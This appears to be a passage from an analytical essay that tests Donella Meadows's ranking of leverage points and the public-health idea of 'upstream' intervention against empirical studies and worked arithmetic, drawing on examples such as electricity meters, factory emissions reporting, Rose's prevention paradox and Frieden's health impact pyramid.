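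Slowing growth can also be better when there is no delay, if the harm comes from each new case and not from the size of the stock. Suppose the virus steals a computer's passwords at the moment of infection, so that cleaning the machine later doesn't undo the theft. In the example where both measures left 887 machines infected after a year, the lower g would lead to about 1,018 new infections and the higher r to about 1,357.

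The last row of the table concerns the length of delays, which Meadows ranks ninth. The peak depends on g multiplied by the delay, so cutting either by a quarter lowers the peak by the same amount. A shorter delay doesn't stop the growth that follows, because g is still larger than r. If r were 0.13, though, removal after 7.5 months would do about as well as the lower g. Meadows ranks delays low because people can seldom change them, but that reason doesn't apply to a program that takes ten months to write.

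So her order holds if slowing growth can start before correction can, the peak or the new cases do irreversible harm, and slowing growth doesn't cost much more than correction. If the security update took ten months to reach anyone, lowering g would no longer reduce the peak more than raising r would. The advantage comes from acting early, which reinforcing loops often allow but don't guarantee.

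Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make the same point about timing. Lockdowns and border closures do most good early in a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease. By the time they know more, the measures may no longer work. Kolt et al. argue that the case for strong intervention can therefore weaken as evidence improves, and that this could apply to AI systems that spread quickly and cause failures in other systems. Early action is also more likely to be a mistake, because someone who cut g whenever they suspected growth would spend a lot of money on viruses that were about to die out.

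### Meters, factory emissions and subsidised housing

Meadows relies on cases to support the claim that information outranks numbers, which the arithmetic can't test. Her favourite is a subdivision of identical houses. Some had the electric meter in the basement and others in the front hall, where residents saw it turning faster or slower as they used power. Prices were the same, but the houses with the meter in the hall used 30 percent less electricity.

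She introduces this with the words "the story goes" and gives no source. Later trials found much smaller effects. Britain's Energy Demand Research Project, which ran in about 60,000 homes and reported in 2011, tested smart meters with displays that showed residents their electricity use in real time. These displays are similar to a meter in the front hall, and they typically reduced electricity use by around 3 percent. *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) pooled 156 field trials of many kinds of information and found an average saving of 7.4 percent. Savings tended to be smaller in the more rigorous trials, and were about 2 percent in the most rigorous ones.

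A saving of 2 or 3 percent may still be good value if the display is cheap. But it is about a tenth of the effect in the story, and it isn't obviously more than changing a number, such as the price of electricity, could achieve. If a 10 percent price rise cut use by 3 percent, which is plausible, the display would save about as much electricity as the price rise. Whether it had more leverage for the money and political effort required would depend on the price of displays and on how much voters minded paying more for electricity.

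Information and price can also work together. *Knowledge Is (Less) Power* (Jessoe and Rapson, 2014) reports a randomised trial in Connecticut in which households faced short, sharp price rises. Those only warned of the higher price cut their use by 0 to 7 percent, while those that also had a display cut it by 8 to 22 percent. A ranking that scores each leverage point separately cannot capture this interaction, because much of the display's value depended on also changing a number, the price.

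Meadows's other main example of information as a leverage point is the Toxics Release Inventory, a 1986 US requirement that factories publish their emissions of hazardous chemicals each year. She says that there were no fines or limits on those emissions, and that they had dropped 40 percent by 1990. One chemical company cut its emissions by 90 percent to get off a list of the ten worst polluters.

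The evidence is better for this case than for the meters. In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries, as one would expect if embarrassment or worried investors had prompted the cuts.

The reported figures are a weak point because they came from the factories themselves, which could estimate their emissions without measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings didn't always show the large drops that factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that some factories reported inaccurately.

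Factories that handled less than a threshold amount of a chemical didn't have to report it either, so a factory that fell just below the threshold seemed to have cut its releases to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to about 40 percent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. If the effect were that large nationally, a reported drop of 40 percent would be a real drop of about 24 percent.

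That would still be a large effect for a reporting rule, but the 40 percent is a poor guide to how much the rule reduced pollution. The inventory began everywhere in the country at once, and there were no comparable earlier figures, so nobody knows how fast emissions were already falling. Other laws also regulated some of the chemicals, including lead. Still, the inventory probably did reduce pollution, and it required only some paperwork.

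A different problem is that one of the first leverage points in Meadows's essay belongs near the weak end of her own list. She cites as a classic example a result from Jay Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969), which simulated a city on a fixed area of land. The less subsidised low-income housing the simulated city had, the better off it was, including its poorer residents. In the simulation, the housing attracts poor people faster than the city gains jobs for them, and it takes up land that employers could have used. But Meadows's list ranks physical stocks, such as housing, tenth and numbers, such as subsidies, twelfth.

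Meadows supports the conclusion by noting that city after city was tearing such projects down. Demolition shows that officials had given up on the buildings, not that the city was better off without the subsidy. Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, offers a better test by comparing children whose public housing in Chicago was demolished with children in nearby blocks that the city left standing. The displaced children earned about 16 percent more as young adults. This result does not clearly support Forrester, because the displaced families received vouchers towards rent elsewhere. They exchanged one housing subsidy for another and moved to less poor neighbourhoods.

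*Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?* (Diamond and McQuade, 2019) studied newer housing that developers build with a federal tax credit. This housing raised nearby house prices by about 6.5 percent and reduced crime in low-income neighbourhoods, but nearby prices fell in higher-income ones. Both studies compare places within cities, so they don't directly test how building less subsidised housing affects a whole city. But they suggest that the effect of subsidised housing depends on its type and location, and Forrester's simulation had only one type on one patch of land. It also didn't track people who left the city, so it could not show whether they were better off.

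### Shallow and deep leverage points

Most of the recent work on the list is by sustainability researchers. The grouping into parameters, feedbacks, design and intent comes from Abson, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*. They argued that shallow leverage points (parameters and feedbacks) have limited power to transform a system, and that deep ones (design and intent) are potentially far more powerful.

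Like Meadows, they reason that deeper levels limit what people can do at shallower ones. For example, a more efficient car makes driving cheaper, so people drive more, and part of the saving disappears because the goal of driving more hasn't changed.

Abson and colleagues also allow that shallower levels can influence deeper ones. They list as open questions how far the deeper levels constrain the shallower ones, and whether it is better to act on one leverage point or several. The ranking was supposed to answer nearly the same questions. A summary of the paper for students, from Södertörn University, describes its themes as "more claims for further research than verified facts about systems".

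In 2020, Dorninger, Abson and colleagues examined which levels researchers study. Their review, *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, has the same main title as the earlier paper. They screened 1,906 papers on food and energy systems and kept the 301 that examined or proposed a specific intervention. An intervention could be classified at more than one level. Parameters made up 41 percent of the classifications, feedbacks 17 percent, design 37 percent and intent 5 percent.

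The figure for parameters is less than half what Meadows's guess about attention to numbers would suggest, even though it also covers buffers and physical structure. But the review counts research, and governments may well focus more on numbers than researchers do. The high share for design is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it is proposals to produce and share more knowledge. Researchers who study a problem tend to conclude that it needs more research, which Dorninger and colleagues call almost a natural bias in science.

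Papers that framed the problem as technological mostly intervened in parameters, while those that framed it as social or political leaned towards design and intent. The review shows that deep leverage points get little study and that engineers and sociologists focus on different leverage points, but not that deep interventions work better. Lower emissions and more efficient technology came largely from interventions in parameters, though the review counted expected results as well as observed ones.

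To show that depth matters, researchers would have to classify interventions before knowing their effects, then compare the effects. The categories may be too loose for that. *Factors impacting antimicrobial resistance in the South East Asian food system* treats balancing loops, such as stricter control of antibiotic use, as deep leverage points because they would reach many parts of the food and health systems and might change how the whole behaves. The four-level scheme makes these loops shallow. The paper also treats better waste water treatment as deep, although it is physical structure, which the scheme makes shallow too. These may be sensible judgements about what would help, but if a measure counts as deep because people expect it to have a large effect, the claim that deep measures have large effects can't be proved wrong.

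A table in *Changes in the transformative potential of action proposals in Finnish Red Lists*, a study of plans to protect threatened species, has a similar problem. It uses public outreach as an example of transcending paradigms (first on Meadows's list), changing goals (third) and strengthening a reinforcing loop (seventh). *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* goes further and uses the four levels to measure transformation, so a deeper intervention counts as more transformative whether or not it affects wildlife.

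Some evidence suggests that deep interventions do poorly on their own. *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations* found that projects aimed at people's values and behaviour, for example by raising awareness, had limited potential when they offered nothing concrete and easy to do. Most projects with transformative potential combined shallow and deep leverage points. These findings rest on judgements of what the projects could do, not measured results, but they agree with the trial of electricity displays and prices.

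People can also recognize a deep leverage point but be unable to act on it. In the part of Ethiopia that Riechers and colleagues describe, most of the local people researchers interviewed could name ways to weaken the dominant institutions and goals, but many felt powerless to carry out any of them. For these people, the leverage per unit of effort was close to zero, however large the effect of a change would have been.

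The most direct challenge to the ranking comes partly from people who helped to build it. *Reconceptualizing the role of socioeconomic material stocks in the leverage points framework* (2026), by Haas, Abson and colleagues including Dorninger, criticizes the framework for having "pigeonholed" material stocks, such as buildings, roads and machines, as shallow leverage points. The paper argues that existing stocks drive environmental damage, encourage wasteful habits and lock societies into their present course. Stocks can also affect how people see a problem. Someone who lives in a suburb with no shops within walking distance has to drive, and may then think of a traffic jam as a shortage of road.

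If that is right, physical structure and beliefs help to produce each other, so influence does not run only from paradigms down to physical structure. Meadows could accept much of this, since she ranked physical structure low only because it is hard to rebuild. It is a bigger problem for the four-level scheme, in which a low rank signals little power to transform. Haas and colleagues still find Meadows's list useful, but they want people to coordinate action on several leverage points, including material stocks, instead of looking for a single deep one.

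Others have kept the levels but treated their order as less strict. In *Five Ps*, Nabavi and Browne (2022) adapt the list to AI and say that their zones are not a fixed hierarchy of change, though they still see the most potential in changing a system's purpose. Their example is a social media company that adjusts its algorithms to reduce misinformation. If its business still depends on keeping people engaged, they argue, the algorithms will go on rewarding inflammatory posts. This is a good reason to examine the company's goal, but it doesn't show that changing the goal is the best use of a reformer's time. Nabavi and Browne note that a company is unlikely to support changes that could cost it revenue.

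A different response is to set the ranking aside and calculate where the leverage lies in each system. Many researchers now do this with causal loop diagrams, in which arrows link each cause to its effect. They treat the diagram as a network and look for the most central factors, such as the one that most often lies on the shortest path between two others. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that used this method, 22 of them from 2021 or later. Some of the results had gone into policy recommendations.

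Crielaard and colleagues tested the method on five diagrams of the same system, which covered body weight and social norms about it. The diagrams differed only in choices that any modeller might reasonably make, such as whether to show an intermediate step. One left out a factor that was just the difference between two others, so a simulation built from it would behave the same. Even so, the method didn't reliably identify the same leverage points in all five. They concluded that using it in this way is premature at best and may be wrong.

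Simulation is more dependable because an analyst can change each lever by 1 percent and see what happens, as with the infected computers. But it needs data and modelling skills that many groups don't have. It can also only test what someone can express as an equation, which is fairly easy for a tax rate or a delay and very hard for a paradigm.

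## The upstream tradition in public health

McKinlay's 1975 paper bases its advice to go upstream on an argument about who profits when people fall ill, not on a simulation. He claims that most of the money goes to rescuing people who are already ill, though he gives no budget figures, and he complains that health workers turn from one disease to the next "without really solving anything".

He then argues that "manufacturers of illness" keep the rescuers busy. These are people, interest groups and companies whose ordinary business produces disease and death as a by-product. They need not want anyone to be ill. For example, cigarette companies sell a product that gives some of their customers lung cancer.

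His main example is food, then a $161 billion industry in the United States. It spent about $2 billion a year on advertising, and Coca-Cola alone spent $71 million in 1971. The average adult ate 126 pounds of sugar a year. Compared with twenty years earlier, Americans ate 21 to 25 percent less dairy food, fruit and vegetables, and 70 to 80 percent more sugary snacks and soft drinks. McKinlay thought the reason was profit. Processed food is cheaper to make than the real thing and keeps for months, so a company can buy ingredients when they are cheap and sell the product when prices rise.

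McKinlay took the size of the industry from a magazine article and gives no source for several of the other figures. Even if the figures are all correct, they show only that diets got worse while companies advertised heavily, not that the advertising made diets worse. He reasons that companies wouldn't spend so much on advertisements that didn't work, but an advertisement for Coca-Cola can work by taking customers from Pepsi, even if nobody drinks more soda. He also exaggerates when he says that people in poor countries who don't eat sugar "never get" diseases such as diabetes and cancer.

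Finally, McKinlay argues that health workers arrive after people already have the habit and advertisers have tied it to things people value. If parents believe that good parents give their children candy, a nurse who advises against it seems to be asking them to be worse parents. McKinlay also mentions the competitive, impatient "Type A" personality, which researchers had linked to heart disease. Doctors were telling men with this personality to relax while employers advertised in the *New York Times* for "aggressive self-starters".

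He concluded that even preventive medicine comes too late. In his scheme, companies encourage risky behaviour, which leads to disease. Doctors treat the disease and prevention campaigns try to change the behaviour, but hardly anyone deals with the companies. He thought these campaigns amount to blaming people who were pushed into the river for not being able to swim.

His remedy was a tax on advertising. For every $1 million a cigarette company spent on advertisements, it would have to give $3 million to health work through an independent government agency. A company with $8 million to spend could then buy only $2 million of advertising. Makers of useless but fairly harmless products, such as nasal sprays, would pay one dollar for each dollar of advertising. He also wanted to curb lobbying, but admitted that he did not know what to recommend.

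McKinlay thought the companies at the start of the chain offered the greatest potential for change, and wrote of the "ultimate futility" of work further down. The history of life expectancy supports only part of this view. Frieden (2010), in *A Framework for Public Health Action*, credits the large gains of the early twentieth century mostly to clean water, fewer infections and better living standards. But he attributes the smaller gains after 1950 mainly to treating heart disease and controlling its risk factors, such as smoking and high blood pressure, and McKinlay would have called much of that work downstream.

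McKinlay (1998), in *Paradigmatic obstacles to improving the health of populations*, later divided health measures into three levels and asked for a balance among them. Downstream measures are for people already ill, and include treatment, rehabilitation and patient education. Midstream measures try to lower the risk of people likely to fall ill, or to persuade people not to take up risky habits. Upstream measures are policies aimed at whole populations, such as taxes and laws. To get older people to exercise, for example, a doctor could talk to patients one at a time, or a government could give tax incentives to physically active people.

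McKinlay now wrote that putting all the money upstream would be as distorted as the existing arrangement. He cited the "rule of halves" for high blood pressure: half the people who have it know about it, half of those get treatment, and half of those get treatment that works. So of 1,000 people with high blood pressure, 125 have it under control. That could be a reason to reduce salt in everyone's food or to find and treat the other 875, and McKinlay wanted to do both.

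### Heart disease at four levels of prevention

Medicine has an older set of names for early and late measures. Consider a bus driver who may or may not develop heart disease.

Primordial prevention stops risk factors from developing in a population. For example, when food companies put less salt in bread, fewer people who eat it see their blood pressure rise as they get older, even if they don't know the recipe has changed. *Translating evidence into policy for cardiovascular disease control in India* uses the term for strategies that reduce several risk factors across a whole population.

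Primary prevention is meant to keep a disease from starting. The driver's arteries are healthy but his blood pressure is high, so he takes a pill for it and gives up smoking.

Secondary prevention catches a disease before it does much damage. The driver feels well, but a test shows that his arteries have begun to narrow, and his doctor treats him to prevent a heart attack.

Tertiary prevention limits the harm from an established disease. After the driver's heart attack, a rehabilitation programme helps him get back to work. Physical therapists have mostly worked at this level, according to *Addressing Health Care Access Disparities Through a Public Health Approach*.

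People don't use these names consistently. Cardiologists often use "secondary prevention" to mean giving drugs after a first heart attack to prevent another. McKinlay's secondary prevention includes lowering the risk of people who aren't ill yet, which is primary prevention in the bus driver's case. *The concept of prevention* notes that some heart specialists have called rehabilitation "quaternary" prevention, a fourth level that others define differently. It adds that many people now regard high blood pressure as a disease in its own right. If they are right, the driver's pill treats one disease to prevent another, and its level of prevention depends on which disease is being considered.

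### Many people at small risk

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, thought doctors were confusing two questions. One is why a particular person gets a disease when others around him don't. The other is why the disease is common in one population and rare in another. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, a recent restatement of his argument, stresses that the two questions can have different answers.

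Rose compared the blood pressures of middle-aged civil servants in London with those of Kenyan nomads. Pressures varied by about the same proportion within each group, probably for much the same reasons, which Rose took to be mainly genetic. But the whole distribution was higher in London. Rose would call the civil servants with the highest readings "sick individuals" and London a "sick population". A researcher who studied only Londoners might explain every difference between them and still not find out why high blood pressure was so common there.

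The hardest cause to find is one that affects everybody. If every adult smoked twenty cigarettes a day, a study comparing people with and without lung cancer would find no difference in their smoking. It might find a difference in their genes, and the researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

Rose therefore distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the people most likely to fall ill, from a population strategy, which tries to lower everyone's risk. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a 20 percent chance of a heart attack over some period and 900 have a 5 percent chance.

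| | High-risk group | Everyone else | Total cases | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 | 45 | 65 | 0 |
| Halve the risk of the high-risk group | 10 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk by a fifth | 16 | 36 | 52 | 13 |
| Do both | 8 | 36 | 44 | 21 |

The population strategy prevents more heart attacks, although it does much less for each person. Most heart attacks happen to people at low risk, because there are so many people at low risk. Even a treatment that eliminated the high-risk group's risk would leave 45 cases among everyone else.

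The result depends on the numbers, though. The population measure has to cut everyone's risk by more than about 15 percent to prevent more than ten cases. If the 100 people at high risk had a 50 percent chance of a heart attack, halving their risk would prevent 25 cases, while cutting everyone's risk by a fifth would prevent only 19.

Under the high-risk strategy, the town also has to pay to screen all 1,000 people to find the 100 it will treat. If screening costs $20 a person and treatment costs $500, the town pays $70,000 to prevent ten heart attacks, or $7,000 each. The population measure is cheaper per heart attack prevented if it costs less than $91 a person. Taking some salt out of bread would probably cost far less than that, and a personal exercise coach would cost far more.

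Most cases of a disease often occur among people who aren't at high risk. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening programme*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a group of people for 29 years and found that most future cases of dementia came from those at normal risk. Most people at high risk didn't develop it. In McKinlay's 1998 example, the 2.5 percent of people with the highest blood pressure are in great danger but account for a very small proportion of deaths from heart disease and stroke. Frieden adds that the risk of heart disease starts to rise at readings too low for doctors to treat. By his estimate, even perfect treatment would fail to prevent almost half of the disease that raised blood pressure causes.

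### The prevention paradox

Rose's conclusion has an awkward consequence, which he called the prevention paradox. A measure that does a lot of good for a population may do very little for each person who takes part. In the town, the measure lowers a low-risk person's chance of a heart attack from 5 percent to 4 percent. Of the 900 people in that group, nine avoid a heart attack because of the measure, 36 have one anyway, and the other 855 would not have had one even without it.

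This makes the measure hard to promote. If it asks people to give up something they enjoy, most will get nothing in return, and the nine who benefit will never find out. Rose thought doctors would get discouraged too, because when prevention succeeds, nothing happens. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation* describes a tendency to shift the focus back to individuals, because it is easier to justify spending money on people who are visibly at risk.

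Harm is a more serious problem. Suppose a drug causes harm as bad as a heart attack in 2 percent of people who take it. If it halves the risk of everyone in the high-risk group, it saves ten people and harms two. If the whole town takes a drug that causes harm at the same rate but cuts risk by a fifth, it saves 13 people and harms 20. Rose's example was clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In a World Health Organization trial, it seems to have killed more people than it saved, though fatal complications occurred in only about one person in 1,000 each year.

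*Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes people for accepting Rose's argument but forgetting his warnings about anxiety, needless medical treatment and side effects. Rose also proposed a rule for managing these risks. One can presume that a measure is fairly safe if it removes something unusual from people's lives, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air. If it adds something new, such as a drug, its supporters should have to show that it is safe. By this rule, a plan to put everyone over 50 on a pill needs much better evidence than a plan to clean up the air.

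The population measure also raises a question of fairness, because it leaves the 100 people at high risk with a 16 percent chance of a heart attack, while the high-risk strategy would have brought it down to 10 percent. Someone who thinks the town owes most to the people in most danger could reasonably choose the high-risk strategy, even though it prevents ten heart attacks instead of thirteen. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* treats this as a possible conflict between protecting vulnerable people and doing as much good as possible.

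It also asks what a person's risk is, since the 5 percent in the example is an average. If a better test could divide the 900 into 100 people with a 36 percent risk and 800 with a risk of about 1 percent, the high-risk strategy would look much better, because doctors could reach 56 of the 65 expected cases by treating 200 people. So part of the case for population measures is that doctors can't predict well who will fall ill, and that part gets weaker as prediction improves. Rose's point about London would still stand, because even a perfect test wouldn't explain why the average was so high.

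In practice, a town can usually use both the population strategy and the high-risk strategy, and Rose wanted both. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* describes his advice as a dual strategy and gives Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats as an example of the population half. Rose preferred to find and control the causes that make a disease common, and he regarded the high-risk strategy as something to use while those causes are unknown or can't be controlled.

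### Why the gap between rich and poor returns

Rose's arithmetic gives the total number of heart attacks, but not how they are distributed between rich and poor. Suppose the 100 people at high risk are poor and the other 900 aren't. Cutting everyone's risk by a fifth narrows the gap in risk between the two groups from 15 percentage points to 12, but the poor are still four times as likely to have a heart attack. Sociologists have found that this "social gradient", the tendency for health to improve with each step up in income or education, is very hard to get rid of.

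The gap in health between social classes in the United States persisted after better sanitation and mass vaccination curbed the diseases that poor people had once caught from dirty water and crowded housing. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin wrongly concluded that the gap had already closed, reasoning that little remained to make lower-class Americans fall ill more often than anyone else. In 2005, American men aged 25 to 64 with less than twelve years of schooling died at a rate of 821 per 100,000 a year, compared with 249 for those with more than twelve.

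Link and Phelan's *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* (1995) explains Kadushin's mistake. He correctly saw that the old links between poverty and disease were disappearing, but he didn't expect new ones to replace them. Until the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more than richer ones. Then people learned that smoking was dangerous, and the better-off were more likely to quit and less likely to start.

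Link and Phelan call social position a "fundamental cause" of disease. Phelan, Link and Tehranifar (2010), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities*, set out four conditions that a fundamental cause has to meet:

- It affects many diseases.
- It does so through many risk factors.
- It involves access to resources that people can use to avoid risks, or to suffer less when they do fall ill.
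- Its link with health survives over time, because new pathways replace old ones.

The resources in the third condition are money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful social connections. They matter because people can use them against almost any threat to their health. A rich family can leave town during a cholera epidemic or pay for a good cardiologist to treat heart disease. The family also gets some protection without trying, because a house in an expensive neighbourhood usually comes with cleaner air and less traffic.

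The gap in death rates between rich and poor can return after it has narrowed. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 poor people die each year, and 20 in every 1,000 rich people. A city cleans up its water, which prevents five of these deaths among the poor and one among the rich. The rates are now 25 and 19, so the gap has fallen from ten to six. Then someone invents a screening test for cancer. Rich people hear about it first and can take a morning off to have it, so it prevents six deaths among them and two among the poor. The rates are now 23 and 13, and the gap is ten again.

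Cleaning the water saved lives, mostly poor ones, and left both groups better off than when they started. But it couldn't stop rich people from making better use of the next discovery. Link and Phelan add that the gap between rich and poor persists only if new diseases, risks or treatments keep appearing. Otherwise it would shrink each time someone closed a pathway, and Kadushin would eventually have been right.

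If resources are what protect the rich, as the theory holds, they should help little against a disease that nobody knows how to prevent or treat. Phelan and colleagues report that the gap in death rates is larger for highly preventable causes of death, such as lung cancer, than for less preventable ones, such as brain cancer. Smoking could explain most of this difference, because it leads to several of the preventable diseases. But they also cite a comparison of survival after diagnosis for 53 types of cancer. Black, Hispanic and Native American patients did worse than white patients, and the difference was much larger for cancers that doctors can treat well.

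Richer Americans used to have higher cholesterol than poorer ones. According to a study by Chang and Lauderdale that Phelan and colleagues describe, this reversed once statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, came into wide use.

New medical discoveries don't always create a lasting gap in health. When the polio vaccine appeared, people with more resources got it first, but the government soon approved it for wide distribution and polio almost disappeared from the United States. But the Pap test for cervical cancer has existed since the 1940s, and poorer women are still less likely to have it. Whether a gap lasts depends a lot on how people get access to the discovery.

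The theory has weak spots. Poverty can make people ill, but illness can also make people poor, and Link and Phelan accept that the evidence favours the second explanation for schizophrenia. Women also generally have fewer resources than men, yet they live longer. Phelan and colleagues suggest that men sometimes pursue status at the expense of their health, for instance by refusing to admit weakness. That may be true, but a theory is hard to disprove if it can explain away any exception this way. Phelan and colleagues recognise this problem and want researchers to say in advance where they expect such exceptions.

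If income is a fundamental cause, one can still ask what determines people's incomes. In *Epidemiology and the Macrosocial Determinants of Health*, Putnam and Galea (2008) want researchers to study taxes, zoning laws and the conduct of companies, which brings them close to McKinlay. Social epidemiologists have mostly studied more personal factors, such as who a person's friends are. Putnam and Galea argue that governments can do little about those factors but change taxes all the time. Other epidemiologists had already raised the same worry as the WHO report, that conclusions about causes become less secure further upstream. Putnam and Galea treat this as a reason to develop better methods, but until those methods exist, a government that changes a tax to improve health will often be guessing at the size of the effect.

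Phelan and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap by making incomes and other resources more equal, and by choosing measures that protect people whatever their resources, such as air bags, which work without the driver having to fasten anything. Similarly, meat inspection protects everyone who buys meat, while advice about washing cutting boards protects only those who hear and follow it. Air bags and meat inspection are structural measures, meaning that they change the conditions people live in without relying on each person to act.

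### Frieden's health impact pyramid

Frieden published his pyramid while he was head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It sorts public health measures into five tiers by how many people they reach and how much effort they require from each person.

| Tier, from the base up | Example for heart disease |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic factors | Less poverty and more education |
| Changing the context | Less salt and no artificial trans fat in packaged food |
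| Long-lasting protection | Treatment for tobacco addiction |
| Clinical care | Drugs for high blood pressure |
| Counselling and education | Advice on diet and exercise |

Frieden assumes that measures nearer the base of his pyramid do more for a population because they reach more people and need less effort from them. His figures for smoking show how the need for individual effort limits what measures in the upper tiers achieve. Clear advice from a doctor doubles the success rate among smokers who want to quit, but 90 percent of them still fail. Drugs can triple the rate, but about two thirds still fail, and most smokers don't get that treatment.

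Blood pressure drugs have the same difficulty. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a heart attack, doctors prescribe it to 60 percent of the people who need it, and a third of those patients don't take it. Only 40 percent of the people who need the drug take it, so it cuts the whole group's risk by 20 percent, not 50. A change to packaged food that cut the group's risk by 20 percent without requiring any effort from them would work just as well, and it would also reach people whose blood pressure nobody had measured.

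The assumption about effort fits some measures better than others. Frieden defines the second tier as measures whose benefits people would have to make an effort to avoid. Fluoride in the public water supply fits this definition, because anyone who brushes their teeth or makes tea will get it. But he also includes tobacco taxes and bicycle-friendly streets, and people can miss out on the benefits of those without any effort. These measures make a healthy choice easier or an unhealthy one more expensive, but people still have to make the choice. A smoker, for example, can pay the tax and carry on smoking.

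Frieden writes that action on poverty and education, the base of the pyramid, has the greatest *potential* to improve health, but that changes to the context are generally the most effective public health measures. So he isn't claiming that anti-poverty programmes have done more for health than clean water or safe roads. He also notes that economic growth can increase heart disease, because people eat, smoke and drive more. Measures in the middle of the pyramid can be enormously valuable too. For example, he credits vaccines, which are in the third tier, with preventing 2.5 million child deaths a year.

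Measures nearer the base of the pyramid tend to need more political effort. Health education, at the top, needs little political support and few people object to it. Frieden says this is why anti-smoking lessons in schools are more popular than tobacco taxes, although the evidence consistently shows that the lessons do little or nothing. A tax on sugary drinks has to overcome opposition from the companies that sell them, and reducing poverty may mean changing much of how a society works. A health department with a small budget and a year to spend it may therefore do more good with a measure from the middle of the pyramid that it can carry out. Frieden recommends working at every tier and says that the best measure will depend on the problem and on what is feasible.

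## What upstream means and how it differs from leverage

Frieden placed tobacco taxes near the base of his pyramid because they reach so many smokers. McKinlay wanted to tax cigarette advertising to restrain the companies that pay for it. Most people in public health would call both taxes upstream, the first because it reaches many people and the second because it acts on a few people who have a lot of power.

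McMahon (2021), in *Framing action to reduce health inequalities*, reviewed 24 articles that argue for going upstream and found that they proposed quite different things. Some proposed rules that make everyone's surroundings healthier, such as smoke-free laws. Others proposed raising the incomes of poor people or changing the balance of power between men and women. Still others used "upstream" to mean a way of working, such as lobbying politicians or letting residents lead a campaign. *Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* puts measures against the unequal distribution of power, resources and wealth furthest upstream, but adds that most measures are hard to label as simply upstream or downstream.

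"Upstream" has at least five meanings, which are easiest to tell apart in a single example.

| Meaning of upstream | Example from smoking |
|---|---|
| Earlier in time | Keeping a teenager from starting, compared with helping a 60-year-old to quit |
| Further back in a chain of causes | Advertising, which leads people to smoke, compared with smoking, which gives them cancer |
| Affecting more people | A tax that every smoker pays, compared with a doctor's advice to one patient |
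| Holding more power over others | The directors of a cigarette company, compared with a shopkeeper who sells its products |
| Earlier in a chain of production | The farm that grows the tobacco, compared with the factory that makes the cigarettes |

Many AI safety researchers have the order of production in mind when they call training upstream.

These meanings can conflict. A campaigner who follows the order of production will start with the tobacco farmer, who has far less power than the cigarette company that comes later. The farmer has little say over how many cigarettes people smoke, and if he switches to maize, the company can buy its leaf from someone else.

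One cause can also come before another in time without being further back in the same chain of causes. Ross and Kendler, in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, discuss a simple model of stomach cancer in which the risk depends on a person's genes and on how much processed meat they eat. People have their genes before they eat any processed meat, but in this model the genes don't affect the diet. Eating less processed meat lowers the risk whatever genes a person has.

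Even the river story has more than one reading. McMahon cites Lundberg's objection that the story was originally about timing, and meant reaching people before they are in the water. Van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, read it as a story about power. They complain that people now usually talk of patients "falling" into the river, when McKinlay had somebody pushing them, and that this draws attention away from companies. They suggest that a canal might be a better image, because people dig canals, and companies have helped create the conditions that make the water dangerous.

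Van Schalkwyk and colleagues are surely right about McKinlay, who spent most of his paper on companies. But that doesn't mean everyone in the river was pushed. They cite an estimate that the products of four industries (tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels) account for at least a third of preventable deaths. That is a huge number of people, but even if the true share is much higher, some people fall in without being pushed.

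McMahon answers such criticisms by saying that all metaphors break down under scrutiny, and that it matters more whether this one persuades people and helps them see what they could do. That may be enough for a speech, but a health department needs to know which kind of upstream work it is paying for.

### The argument for going upstream

The usual argument for going upstream is about causes, and it has four premises:

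- The harm has an earlier cause.
- Removing that cause removes what follows from it.
- Somebody can change the cause.
- The change arrives in time to prevent the harm.

If all four are true, acting on the earlier cause will prevent some harm. To show that it is the best option, one also has to compare it with acting later.

Nearly every harm has an earlier cause, but most have several. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) gives the example of lung cancer in people who smoke and also breathe in asbestos. Some of them get cancer only because of the combination, so removing either cause would have prevented their cancer.

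In a hypothetical group of 100 people with lung cancer, 20 would have got it anyway, 30 got it because of smoking alone, 10 because of asbestos alone, and 40 because of the two together. Without smoking, 70 of them would have avoided it, and without asbestos, 50 would have. These figures add up to 120, but removing both causes would have prevented only 80 cases. So even if an upstream cause accounts for 70 percent of a harm, measures further downstream could still prevent more than 30 percent.

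Experts have made this mistake easy to fall into. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a famous table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, and their best estimates added up to 97 percent. Krieger points out that Doll and Peto knew such shares can overlap. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more" percent.

When an outcome has several causes, the earliest one can also be a poor target. The inherited condition phenylketonuria causes intellectual disability only in people who have the faulty gene and eat phenylalanine, a substance found in ordinary food. In that sense the disability is both 100 percent genetic and 100 percent environmental. The gene comes first, but changing the diet is enough to prevent the disability.

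In other cases, removing a cause doesn't change the outcome because another takes its place. If two people are pushing others into the river, and the second pushes in anyone the first misses, arresting only the first will save nobody.

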